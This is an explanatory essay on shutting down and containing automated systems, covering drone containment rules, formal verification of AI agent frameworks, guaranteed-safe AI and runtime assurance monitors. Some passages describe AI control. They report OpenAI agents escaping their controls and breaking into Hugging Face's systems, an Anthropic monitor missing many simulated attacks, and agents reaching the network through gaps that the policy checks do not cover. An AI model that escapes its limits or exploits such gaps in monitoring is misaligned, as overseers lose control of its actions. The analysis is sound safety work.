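Research on interruption has mostly concerned users who change their minds. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted six models 60% of the way through each of 165 tasks on websites. When the interruption added a requirement, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 55% of the tasks, while the three open-weight models completed between 23% and 30%. The researchers did not compare these results with those of agents that had the full request from the start, so some failures may reflect the difficulty of the tasks. The experiment also provides little evidence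 about whether agents obey an order to stop, since they were supposed to carry on.

### Emergency shutdown at AI companies

AI companies have published more about detecting dangerous behaviour than about clearing up after stopping an agent. OpenAI changed its procedures after its agents escaped their controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

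Pausing by default is sensible because it prevents an undecided reviewer from leaving the agent running indefinitely. But in 30 minutes, the agent in the migration example would move another 3,000 records while staff investigated. An automatic pause at the first alert, with up to 30 minutes to decide whether to lift it, would avoid this but cause more unnecessary stops.

Anthropic also monitors AI with an AI system that can flag suspicious behaviour, delay risky actions and alert people. In a test with 40 simulated attacks, each repeated ten times, the monitor missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. A shutdown procedure that depends on such a monitor will often fail to start.

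Axios also notes that a powerful AI system running on many computers can't be turned off by unplugging one of them. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that AI chips should stop working without a valid licence. Withdrawing the licences would stop a model on every licensed chip, but it would still stop agents immediately. It would not cancel a payment or remove a program that an agent had installed on someone else's server.

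### When the off state is harmless

Theoretical work on shutdown usually asks whether a capable AI would let people switch it off. Soares and co-authors (2015) analysed a method called utility indifference, which adjusts the AI's rewards so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing a shutdown order. What the AI leaves behind when it switches off is a separate problem, and simple models often remove it by writing the benefit to people as

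*U* = *s* × (benefit of staying on),

where *s* is 1 if the AI stays on and 0 if it switches off. Switching off then always scores exactly zero, whatever the AI was doing at the time.

More careful proofs state this as a condition called caution, which requires the expected benefit to people if the AI switches off to be at least zero. Some proofs assume that the condition holds for everything the AI might do. Designers can also require the agent to meet it, so that people could switch the agent off at any moment without net harm. The migration agent comes close to meeting the condition if it moves each batch in one transaction and holds its emails until the end. It fails if it deletes the old records first and copies them an hour later.

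The assumption that stopping is safe usually holds for a chatbot that only answers questions, because switching it off just leaves an unfinished reply. It also holds for an agent in a sealed test environment that the operator can discard. It fails when the agent has changed things outside its environment that nobody can restore, or when something else is triggered because the agent stops responding.

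Stopping can also be unsafe when people have come to rely on the agent. Conitzer discusses a design that gives an AI the goal of switching itself off, as a safeguard in case it becomes more capable than its makers expected. The AI might work well for years without managing to switch itself off, then succeed after people have come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival. A hospital whose agent schedules every operation faces a smaller version of this problem. The agent's safe state has to include another way to run the schedule, and staff need to practise using it while the agent still works.

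## Writing a containment objective

A containment objective states precisely what limits a system or its effects must stay within, and with what probability or certainty. Because a safe state defines only where the system should end up, the objective also specifies how far the system may stray on the way, how often it may fail to arrive, and under what conditions these limits can be guaranteed.

Suppose the manager of a test site writes that "the drone must stay on the site and land safely if anything goes wrong". Every drone has some chance of leaving the site, so nobody can use this rule to decide which drones are fit to fly. The manager could instead write a usable rule with five parts: "In winds below 10 metres per second, the drone or a piece of it comes down outside the fence less than once in 10,000 flight hours."

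| Part | In this example | The problem without it |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The fence | People may disagree about whether the car park is part of the site |
| Quantity | Where the drone or any piece of it lands | A broken propeller could fly over the fence while the drone stays inside |
| Time span | Each hour of flight | A limit per flight and a limit per hour allow different numbers of accidents |
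| Probability or guarantee | Less than 1 in 10,000 | "Must stay" demands a certainty that no drone can offer |
| Assumptions | Wind below 10 metres per second | The promise appears to cover storms |

The time span matters because small rates add up. A drone that flies 100 hours a year at this limit has about a 1% chance of crossing the fence that year, and a fleet of 100 such drones would average about one crossing a year. The assumptions matter just as much, because a safety distance may depend on them. The distance at the Melbourne light show was valid only in winds within the drones' limit.

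A system with a containment objective still needs a defined safe state, because a drone can stay inside the fence and fall on a worker. Breaching the objective also doesn't always cause harm, as when a drone drifts into an empty field next door.

### The zones around a drone flight

European drone rules contain a worked-out objective of this kind. It comes from SORA, a risk assessment method for drone flights that are too risky for the basic rules but do not need the full certification of a passenger aircraft. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, released version 2.5 as *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, adopted it in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). The overall target for people on the ground is less than one death per million flight hours, which EASA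 chose so that drones would pose no more risk to outsiders than crewed aircraft do.

SORA divides the surroundings of a flight into zones.

| Zone | What should happen there |
|---|---|
| Flight geography | Normal flying |
| Contingency volume, around the flight geography | The pilot or autopilot brings the drone back, or lands it safely |
| Ground risk buffer, a strip of ground around both | The flight ends |
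| Adjacent ground area | Nothing, because no drone should get this far |

The flight geography and the contingency volume together form the operational volume. The contingency volume has to be large enough for the drone's response there, such as a return-to-launch, to work. The drone in the earlier geofence example, flying at 12 metres per second, needed 24 metres to stop. A one-second reaction time would add 12 metres and position error another 3, so its contingency volume would have to be at least 39 metres wide.

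The crew should stop trying to recover the planned flight and start emergency procedures when the drone reaches the outer edge of the operational volume. EASA classes a drone beyond this edge as out of control, a state that includes any situation whose outcome "highly relies on providence".

The usual minimum width of the ground risk buffer is the maximum height of the operational volume. A drone that loses power at 120 metres while flying at 15 metres per second falls for about five seconds and travels 74 metres, ignoring air resistance, so a 120-metre buffer is enough. From 30 metres, the same drone would travel 37 metres and overshoot a 30-metre buffer. With a parachute, a drone descending from 120 metres at 5 metres per second in a wind of 10 metres per second drifts 240 metres, twice the width of the buffer. The CAA's *Containment requirements*, the British regulator's version of these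 rules, warns that the simple rule may be inadequate for drones with parachutes or fixed wings.

### How robust the containment must be

SORA rates each safety measure by its integrity (how much it reduces the risk) and its assurance (how good the evidence for that reduction is). The measure's robustness is the lower of the two. A termination system with high integrity therefore has low robustness if the operator has only declared that integrity. For medium assurance, the operator must normally supply evidence, and for high assurance, the authority or a body it appoints must verify the claim.

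The CAA sets these integrity requirements for containment:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the operational volume | Less than once in 1,000 flight hours, or no probable single failure can cause it | As for low | Less than once in 10,000 flight hours, or no remote single failure can cause it |
| After leaving it | End the flight immediately | As for low | As for low |
| Width of the buffer | Normally at least the maximum height | Also allows for likely failures, weather and how the drone comes down | As for medium |
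| Leaving the buffer | No separate requirement | No single failure can cause it | As for medium |

A "probable" failure is one that engineers expect at least once in a drone's working life. A "remote" one is unlikely in the life of a single drone but likely to happen several times across all drones of that type.

The level a flight needs depends on the drone, on how often the operator may lose control of it, on the population density next to the buffer, and on whether an outdoor crowd will gather within a kilometre. A short calculation shows why the neighbours matter. For low-robustness containment, JARUS assumes a 10⁻³ chance that the drone leaves its operational volume and a 10⁻¹ chance that flight termination then fails, as Franken, Metz and Zuidhof (2025), in *Probability of a UAS Flyaway*, report. Multiplying the two gives

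10⁻³ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁴.

Their summary of this step gives all three numbers as plain probabilities, with no time span. In the CAA's criteria, the 10⁻³ is a rate per flight hour. The 10⁻¹ applies once each time a drone leaves, so it has no unit. Multiplying the two gives 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, or one escape beyond the buffer in 10,000 flight hours. Reading the 10⁻³ as a chance per flight would triple the hourly rate for a drone that makes 20-minute flights.

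If flights may cause at most one death per million hours, and a drone escapes once every 10,000 hours, each escape may cause at most 0.01 deaths on average. Meeting that limit is plausible over farmland but much harder to defend beside an open-air concert.

The multiplication also assumes that termination fails in only a tenth of the cases where the drone has left. If a fifth of the escapes come from faults that also disable the termination system, such as the loss of a shared power supply, the chance that termination fails rises from 0.1 to 0.28 and the result rises to 2.8 × 10⁻⁴. This is a good reason for the medium level's rule that no single failure may take the drone beyond the buffer.

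### Flight termination

Flight termination means deliberately ending a flight, even by destroying the vehicle, to protect people outside it. On a drone, it usually means cutting the motors, sometimes with a parachute. A failed autopilot may not pass on a termination command, so the termination system needs its own electronics and power. The CAA also accepts a tether, a second, independent flight controller that brings the drone down under control, or a health monitor that acts when a critical function such as navigation fails.

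Large rockets have traditionally carried explosive charges that split open the propellant tanks or the casing of a solid-fuel booster. Detonating them ends the thrust, and the pieces fall in an area that the launch authorities have kept clear. Without these charges, a rocket that lost its steering could carry hundreds of tonnes of propellant towards a town. After *Challenger* broke up in 1986, a safety officer on the ground destroyed its two boosters, which were still flying out of control.

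Termination is a safe state only because the objective is to protect people outside the vehicle. For anyone aboard, falling or exploding is about the worst possible outcome. SORA's targets cover people who are not involved in the flight, and the method excludes drones that carry passengers. To reuse a cargo drone's termination system in an air taxi, a designer would have to rewrite the objective to include the passengers, and cutting the motors would no longer meet it. On a crewed rocket, the crew has to get away before the charges fire, which Crew Dragon's escape engines make possible. The Shuttle's boosters carried charges even though its crew had no such means of escape.

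### The Dutch operators' objection

Writing for DCRO, the trade association of professional drone operators in the Netherlands, Franken, Metz and Zuidhof argue that a termination device makes a drone less safe, because the device is more likely to malfunction than the drone is to escape. A device that cuts the motors by mistake causes a crash, and one with a parachute may drop the drone onto a road. SORA's definitions give this some support, since EASA counts an unplanned termination as a loss of control even inside the operational volume.

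Franken and colleagues collected records from 37 members, going back to 2011, and from four large foreign operators. The members had counted flights instead of hours, so the researchers assumed that each flight lasted 20 minutes. In a total of 1,411,183 flight hours, the operators reported one flyaway, meaning a flight that ended outside the operational volume after a loss of control. The paper gives the rate as 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, but one event in that many hours is 7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, half that.

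One event is little to estimate a rate from, but if the reports are complete, the true rate is unlikely to be above about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 25 times lower than the 10⁻⁴ that JARUS assumes. At JARUS's rate, these operators should have had about 141 flyaways. They also count drones that came down in the buffer, which JARUS does not.

According to figures from the drone manufacturer DJI, six of its models each leave the operational volume between 0.7 and 3.2 times per 100,000 flight hours. Franken and colleagues concede that operators and manufacturers have an interest in reporting few accidents, but point out that no national authority has published better data. They ask regulators to make reporting safety statistics compulsory, which would be the best way to settle the dispute.

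The data are good evidence that JARUS's assumption is too pessimistic for trained operators with well-maintained drones. But the paper gives no figure for how often termination devices malfunction, so the data do not show that the devices add more risk than they remove. Suppose a device cuts the motors by mistake once in 100,000 hours. Over the operators' 1.4 million hours, it would have caused 14 crashes and prevented at most one flyaway. The 14 drones would have fallen in an area that the operator had chosen and perhaps cleared, while the flyaway could have ended anywhere. At that rate, the device is worth fitting only if a flyaway does more than 14 times as much harm as a crash inside the chosen area. A flyaway probably would not do that much more harm over a uniformly populated suburb, but it might if the drone was flying over an empty car park beside a full stadium.

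Traficom, Finland's transport regulator, came to a similar view in its *Alternative Means of Compliance*, which concerns the previous version of SORA and draws on a Swiss assessment. It argues that the rules required stricter containment in cases where this did not significantly improve safety. Traficom also estimates 10⁻⁴ per flight hour for basic containment, but gets the factor of ten by assuming that gravity and the pilot's efforts bring 90% of uncontrolled drones down inside the buffer. For the stricter level, it assumes 10⁻⁴ exits per flight hour and an independent backup that fails one time in a hundred, which gives 10⁻⁶ exits per flight hour.

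Traficom would reserve the stricter level mainly for flights near very large crowds. Zürich's Street Parade draws about 200,000 people and raises the average population density within a kilometre of the example flight tenfold. A stadium with 30,000 spectators in an already dense district less than doubles it.

The same document shows how easily a target and an estimate can measure different quantities. Traficom's target for airliners is one collision per billion drone flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Its estimate for a drone with basic containment near Las Vegas airport, 2.75 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, is below that target but covers only fatal collisions, assuming that one collision in ten is fatal. The rate for all collisions is 2.75 × 10⁻⁹, nearly three times the target. Helsinki's airport has about a third of the traffic, so the rate there might be just under the target.

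A low exit rate alone would not satisfy the stricter levels. DJI's figures, if an authority accepted them, would meet even the CAA's high-level limit of one exit in 10,000 hours. But the design must also ensure that no single failure, however rare, can make the drone leave the buffer. Even an operator with a perfect record therefore has to show that the drone has an independent way to end the flight.

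### A guarantee over every possible action

Flight records are useful for estimating random faults but much less useful for an AI agent, which may do something new when its task changes or when someone tricks it. A capable agent might also deliberately look for gaps in its limits. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) therefore makes no assumption about how the AI behaves, and proves that the software around the AI enforces a policy whatever action the AI chooses.

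An agent framework is the software that turns a language model's output into actions. In Moon and Varshney's method, the framework must convert each output into a typed action, meaning an item from a fixed list with arguments of a fixed kind, such as "read a file" with the file's location. It then either carries out the action or rejects it. The proof assumes the language model could produce any typed action, so it does not depend on the model's training, intelligence or intentions.

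To state the theorem, let *s* be the framework's state, *a* the action the AI proposes, *e* the effect the framework then produces, and *s*′ the state that follows. The policy Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) is true if that step is allowed. The theorem has two conditions:

1. In a simplified model of the framework, every step satisfies the policy, whatever actions the AI chooses.
2. The implementation and the model start in matching states. Every step of the implementation then matches a step of the model with the same action, and if the model's step is allowed, so is the implementation's.

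If both hold, then for every sequence of actions and every step *i*,

Π(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ*, *eᵢ*, *sᵢ*₊₁) is true.

The proof goes one step at a time. The implementation and the model start in matching states, and by condition 2, each step the implementation takes has a matching step in the model. Every run of the implementation therefore matches a run of the model. By condition 1, every step in the model's run is allowed, so by condition 2, the matching steps in the implementation are allowed too.

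Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a very small agent framework with four types of action. Their policy lets the agent read files only inside one folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny, a program that checks proofs, verified each path through the software in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. The trial covered two simple agents. Larger frameworks have dozens of action types and would need many more cases.

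The guarantee is not probabilistic, but it depends on assumptions. The most important is effect exclusivity, which means that every effect the agent can have on the outside world must pass through the list of typed actions. If the agent can also reach the network through a bug in the programming language or the operating system, it can send data out without contradicting the theorem. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend combining their method with a sandbox, which isolates the whole program from the rest of the computer. The protection also depends on how narrow the actions are. If one approved action is "run any command", the policy has little control over what the command does.

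The method cannot check the meaning of what an agent writes. A policy can restrict an agent to emailing one address, but it cannot establish that the email is true or free of manipulation. The method also does not cover timing, faulty hardware or the effects of several processes running at once.

A proof can even succeed because the policy checks nothing. In one of Moon and Varshney's tests, the policy template had no field for one of the agent's possible actions. The language model left a related field empty, so the statement "every recorded action of this kind is allowed" was true because no such actions were recorded. The specification passed all three of their quality checks. An objective needs a quantity that changes when something goes wrong, so designers should also confirm that the system can reach a state in which each rule has something to check.

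### Blocking forbidden actions may not be enough

When the framework rejects an action, nothing happens. This counts as compliance under the theorem, but doing nothing can be dangerous if the agent has already started something.

Suppose an agent fills a water tank. Its policy allows only two tools, "open valve" and "close valve", and at most 100 steps. The agent opens the valve on step 100. On step 101 it tries to close the valve, but the framework rejects the action because the agent has reached its step limit. The tank overflows, even though every step the agent took satisfied the policy.

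A better policy could allow the agent to open the valve only if enough steps remained to close it. That would prevent this overflow, but not one in which the agent fails to close the valve or its process crashes, because water keeps flowing without any further action for the framework to check. Containment rules limit what the agent may do next, but whether a state is safe depends on what will happen if the agent does nothing more. The tank therefore also needs something that closes the valve at a set water level without the agent's help, such as a float switch.

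Moon and Varshney compare their method with control rods that drop into a nuclear reactor under gravity when active control fails. The comparison also fits because a reactor still needs cooling after the rods drop, though they do not mention this.

### Backup systems suited to the domain

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a broader guarantee that covers an AI's effects on the outside world. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one equipped with three additional components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not. If the world model had included the tank and the incoming water, the verifier could have found the overflow.

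The guarantee is then only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of errors in it. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

For *ε* = 0.0001, this is about 90% after 1,000 steps and 37% after 10,000. One remedy they suggest is to approve the AI for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again.

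They also propose monitoring the system while it runs for signs that the world model is wrong, and disabling the AI if they appear. But they note that switching off the controller of a moving car would be unsafe, so each system needs a trustworthy backup, designed for its domain, that can bring it to a safe state. For an automated car, they suggest a backup that follows a smaller set of essential rules and assumes less about its surroundings. The main system might have to obey traffic law and drive comfortably on the roads it was designed for, while the backup would only have to avoid collisions and stop, but on almost any road. Dropping the comfort requirement makes sense because the backup takes over when the main system's assumptions have failed.

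The proposal is still a research programme. Its hardest part is the world model, because human behaviour is far harder to describe accurately and readably than valves and tanks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving safety for every behaviour within a range of what people might do. This avoids having to predict people, but if the range is too wide, no useful plan can be proved safe.

### Harm compared with doing nothing

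ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, set out to build such tools. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes its plan to develop a "gatekeeper", an AI system that checks what an autonomous agent would do and lets it operate only within agreed limits. The plan also included a backup policy with stronger guarantees, which would take over when the verifier could not approve the main policy.

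As an example of a specification, Dalrymple suggested limiting the probability that the AI harms someone who would not have been harmed "if the AI did nothing". In simplified form,

*P*(a person is injured with the AI acting, and would have been uninjured had it done nothing) ≤ *p*.

The comparison is sensible because some patients die in every hospital, and an AI that schedules operations should not fail its specification over deaths it had no part in. The baseline also works well for an AI whose inaction is harmless, such as one that proposes designs for new buildings.

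It misleads when doing nothing causes harm. Suppose an automated car with one occupant is approaching a stationary lorry, and a cyclist is riding alongside the car. Doing nothing means leaving the steering and brakes as they are. These probabilities are invented.

| What the controller does | Injury to the occupant | Injury to the cyclist | Harm the specification counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0% | 0% |
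| Brakes and swerves | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The occupant would have been injured if the controller had done nothing, so the specification does not count that injury. With a limit of 0.05%, the controller that drives into the lorry passes, while the one that almost certainly saves the occupant fails. The specification measures only the harm that the AI adds, whereas a safe state requires total risk below the threshold *τ*.

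"Doing nothing" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the controller repeats its last command, that it loses power, or that a person drives instead. These baselines give different results, so the specification has to name one.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a more suitable definition of harm in an appendix, based on a default outcome that depends on the context. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than the default when another action would have led to a better one. If the default is that everyone arrives unhurt, driving into the lorry causes harm, because braking would have been better. But somebody has to choose the default, and a manufacturer would benefit from a low one.

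For a system whose inaction is dangerous, a more useful baseline is the best fallback it could have carried out, such as emergency braking by the backup controller. The specification should also limit total risk. Otherwise, a poor backup would make the main system look good by comparison, much as a car that can only brake in its lane has a minimal risk condition that is easy to reach.

ARIA has since changed the programme. Ammann explains in the second version of *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that AI advanced faster than the agency expected, and that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers became less likely. ARIA cancelled the £18 million part of the programme that would have adapted AI models for the gatekeeper, and moved the money to tools that help AI agents write and check mathematical proofs. The aim is now to make society more resilient, starting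 with secure software.

The new thesis still includes the limit on harm relative to doing nothing as an example of what a specification might contain. It also keeps the idea of certifying a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller as one system, although Ammann describes this as one possible application to pursue as the tools mature. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

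## Proving that the safe state can still be reached

A safe state is useful only if the system can still reach it. Each action therefore needs a prior check that a fallback would still work afterwards. A drone's "bingo fuel" trigger is a simple example. It compares the battery time left with the time needed to get home. Control engineers have a general method that can turn such checks into proofs.

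### Invariant and backward reachable sets

The method describes a system's condition at one instant using the numbers needed to predict what it will do next. For a car approaching an obstacle, these are its speed and its distance from the obstacle. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish conditions that are harmless at the moment from conditions that are safe. A car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour has not crashed yet, but it can no longer avoid crashing.

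An invariant set is a set of conditions that the system can stay in once it is there. A backward reachable set contains every condition from which the system can reach a given target without passing through an unsafe one.

In symbols, let *x* be the current condition, and let *b*ₖ(*x*) be the condition *k* time steps after the backup controller takes over at *x*. A set *B* is invariant under that controller if

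*x* ∈ *B* implies *b*ₖ(*x*) ∈ *B* for every *k* ≥ 0.

Let *A* be the set of all harmless conditions, such as those in which the car is not touching anything, and let *c* be the context, as before. If *B* lies inside *A*, the backup can safely reach *B* within *n* steps from

*R*(*c*) = { *x* : *b*ₖ(*x*) ∈ *A* for *k* = 0, 1, …, *n*, and *b*ₙ(*x*) ∈ *B* }.

*B* plays the part of the safe state, and *R*(*c*) contains the conditions from which the fallback to it works.

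A car stopped on level ground with its brakes on can stay there, so that standstill is invariant. On an icy slope the car may slide, so standstill may not be invariant there. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that it could fly in circles instead, though it can do so only until its fuel runs out.

### The same command on a dry road and on ice

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and its backup controller brakes in a straight line after a delay of half a second. For speed *v*, delay *t* and deceleration *a*,

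stopping distance = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*.

The car covers 10 metres during the delay. On a dry road it can brake at 8 metres per second squared and stop in another 25 metres, for a total of 35 metres. On ice it can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, so it needs a total of 110 metres.

Suppose there is a stationary obstacle 60 metres ahead, and the main controller commands the car to hold its speed for another tenth of a second. On the dry road, the car would then have 58 metres left and need 35 to stop, so the command is safe. On ice, the car already needs 50 metres more than it has. Even if it starts its fallback at once, it will hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s (51 km/h).

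The monitor must therefore act earlier on ice. At 20 m/s, the fallback must begin 110 metres from the obstacle instead of 35, which is 3.75 seconds sooner. Alternatively, the car can slow down beforehand. With 60 metres of clear road, it can stop on ice from a speed of up to about 14.5 m/s (52 km/h). In either case, the monitor needs a good estimate of the road's grip before the car brakes hard, and grip is harder to measure than speed or distance.

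### Runtime assurance and the Simplex design

Runtime assurance means checking a system's actions as it runs and replacing those that would leave it without a working fallback. In the best-known version, called Simplex, a capable main controller that nobody has fully verified works alongside a simple backup controller that engineers have proved safe. Each control cycle has four steps:

1. The main controller proposes an action.
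2. The runtime monitor predicts the condition that this action would lead to.
3. If that condition is in *R*(*c*), the system carries out the action.
4. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over immediately and heads for *B*.

The monitor has to check whether the car will still be able to stop at the next check, because checking only whether it can stop now can be too late. Suppose the monitor checks the car on the dry road ten times a second and finds the obstacle 36 metres away. The car could still stop from there, with a metre to spare. But if it holds its speed until the next check, it will have 34 metres left and need 35 to stop. The monitor must therefore reject the command to hold speed and start the fallback now.

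The proof that this switching rule keeps the system safe is by induction. The system starts in *R*(*c*). Suppose it is in *R*(*c*) at some step. If the monitor accepts the main controller's action, the next condition is in *R*(*c*), because the monitor checked this. If the monitor rejects the action, the backup takes one step along a safe path to *B*. The rest of that path is still safe, so the system is still in *R*(*c*). Either way, the system is in *R*(*c*) at the next step, and so at every later step.

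The argument holds for any main controller, including a neural network or a person. In the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American F-16 fighters, the main controller is the pilot. The system continually predicts the path of one fixed recovery, in which the aircraft rolls its wings level and pulls up, and takes over when that path comes too close to the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

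Auto GCAS simulates its recovery in flight. Engineers can instead calculate *R*(*c*) in advance and have the monitor look up the current condition. A lookup is faster, but a region that must be valid in every context is small, so the backup takes over more often than necessary.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, combine the two approaches for a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its planned path. They calculated in advance where the backup could recover, with a separate region for each range of path curvature. As the robot drives, the monitor estimates which bends it could meet before completing a recovery and requires the robot's position and heading to be within the regions for all of them. This gives the main controller more freedom than a single region covering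 every possible bend would. The check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control cycle, and the researchers report that the robot stayed within its limit when they injected faults.

The guarantee seems to have a gap when the curvature changes during a recovery, because each region comes from recoveries on one range of bends. A robot that starts in the regions for both left and right bends could move, while recovering on a left bend, to a position from which it could not recover on a right one. The designers would also need to calculate recoveries during which the curvature changes.

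### The black-box variant

Proving that a backup works from every condition in a region can be very difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) avoids this proof by having the backup propose a plan that the monitor checks before use. The monitor accepts the main controller's action only if a complete, safe recovery follows it.

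The car's plan might be to hold its speed for a tenth of a second and then brake to a stop. If the whole plan is safe, the car carries out the first step and the monitor stores the rest. A tenth of a second later, the backup proposes a new plan, beginning with the main controller's next action. If that plan is unsafe, or the monitor cannot finish checking it in time, the car follows the stored plan and brakes.

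The induction now applies to the stored plan, which is safe at the start. At each step, the monitor either replaces it with a new plan it has checked or uses the next command from the old plan, whose remainder is still safe. The system therefore always has a safe plan, even if both controllers produce dangerous commands. A plan counts as safe only if the system could safely repeat its last command forever, as a stopped car can keep its brakes on.

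Safety alone would be easy to achieve, since a monitor could reject every new plan. In the researchers' aircraft simulations, the starting plan was for all the aircraft to fly in circles forever, so such a monitor would have kept them circling. The researchers therefore also prove that the main controller keeps control when every action it proposes allows a recovery, the backup finds a recovery whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

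In the simulations, groups of F-16s flew towards the centre of a circle. The backup used neural networks based on a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for pairs of aircraft. The monitor required a separation of 1,500 feet (457 metres).

| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
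| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

The monitor prevented the collision among 15 aircraft and let the group of four fly straighter than the networks alone did. But the margin with 15 aircraft was half a foot, which is enough only because the monitor predicted the flights with the same model used to simulate them. A gust could easily use up half a foot in real flight, so the required separation would need to allow for such prediction errors.

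In *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019), the main controller may leave the region where the backup is known to work only if it first provides a sequence of actions that returns there. If it later fails to provide one, the system follows the last stored sequence back, and the backup then keeps control. This makes the backup easier to design, but the main controller has to do more work at every step.

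### Learning when a humanoid can stop

A walking robot is harder to predict than a car because its feet repeatedly gain and lose contact with the floor. Sun and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to estimate whether an emergency stop would succeed. Their robot, a Unitree G1 with 29 joints, takes an object from a conveyor cart, carries it to another area and puts it down. Its fallback is to stand still on both feet with its arms in a set position.

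The researchers took moments from this task, started the fallback from each one in a simulator, and recorded whether the robot reached the stand without falling or hitting anything. The network learned to estimate

*V*(*x*) = probability that a stop beginning at *x* safely reaches the stand in time.

Postures with a high enough *V* make up an estimated version of *R*(*c*), in which a chosen probability of success replaces certainty.

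Most moments in the task are easy to stop from and teach the network little. The researchers' method, PRISM, takes more examples from the parts of the task where the network made large errors earlier. The researchers compared PRISM with taking examples evenly throughout the task.

| Training method, in simulation | Examples | Stoppable moments identified | Unstoppable moments identified |
|---|---|---|---|
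| PRISM, 54 runs of the task | 7,339 | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| Even sampling, 30 runs | 7,212 | 96.4% | 78.3% |
| Even sampling, 54 runs | 12,564 | 94.8% | 89.2% |

With about the same number of examples, PRISM missed 12% of the unstoppable moments, while sampling evenly missed 22%. Some of that gain may come from the greater variety in PRISM's 54 runs. Sampling evenly from 54 runs did slightly better than PRISM but needed 71% more examples, so PRISM's main benefit is reducing the amount of simulation needed.

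The researchers then tested the network on five new runs recorded from the real robot. PRISM identified 94.1% of the unstoppable moments but only 70% of the stoppable ones. If 35% of moments were unstoppable, as in the training data, then in every 1,000 moments the network would miss about 21 unstoppable ones and raise 195 false alarms. The correct answers came from replaying the stops in simulation, so this test does not show that the real robot would have stopped safely.

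Raising the friction in the simulator also reduced the share of unstoppable moments that the network identified, from 88.8% to 74.7%. More grip shortens a car's stopping distance, but it can make a humanoid trip over its own feet because they no longer slide.

At its most cautious setting, the network identified more than 99% of unstoppable moments in simulation, but it also rejected 38% of the stoppable ones. Sun and colleagues argue, unconvincingly, that this accuracy meets the requirements of SIL 2, the second of four reliability levels for industrial safety functions. For a safety function in frequent use, SIL 2 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The network's accuracy is the share of simulated moments it classifies correctly, not an hourly failure rate, and it leaves out failures of the robot's sensors and computers.

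Sun and colleagues also want the monitor to trigger a stop automatically when its confidence falls too low. That could cause the accident it is meant to prevent, because most failed stops happened while the robot was picking up or putting down the object, when its upper body hit something as it moved to the standing pose. The monitor would have to act before the robot reached in, or the robot would have to withdraw its arms before stopping, which is the kind of two-stage recovery the researchers suggest as future work. Their fallback had no information about nearby objects, so improving it might help more than improving the monitor.

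A learned estimate can be accurate on average yet wrong every time in one posture, whereas a proof covers every condition in a stated set if its assumptions hold. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, conclude that common ways of making learned systems more reliable cannot provide strict or even probabilistic guarantees. But fully verifying realistic systems with learned parts is still infeasible, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which recommends Simplex-style checks alongside testing and partial verification. For example, a humanoid could use a learned monitor as an early warning and a simpler, proven limit on speed and reach as the final check.

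### Entering only where a fallback remains

The induction assumes that *R*(*c*) stays the same from one step to the next, but *R*(*c*) can shrink suddenly when the context changes. A car that drives from dry road onto ice may lose its fallback without changing speed. The system should therefore enter a new context only if a fallback will still be available there.

Brettin and colleagues apply the rule to remote driving. In their main example, an automated car reaches a construction site that its software is not designed to handle, so a remote driver guides it through. The software and the remote driver were supposed to back each other up, but if the connection drops halfway, the remote driver can no longer stop the car, and the software can't be relied on because it is outside its operational design domain.

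The proposal to limit remote driving according to what the car's fallback can handle therefore requires a separate onboard system used only for minimal risk manoeuvres. In another example, the automated driving software can handle a motorway in dry weather, remote driving with its fallback can also handle rain, and neither can handle snow. An authority might then allow the car on that motorway in summer but not in winter.

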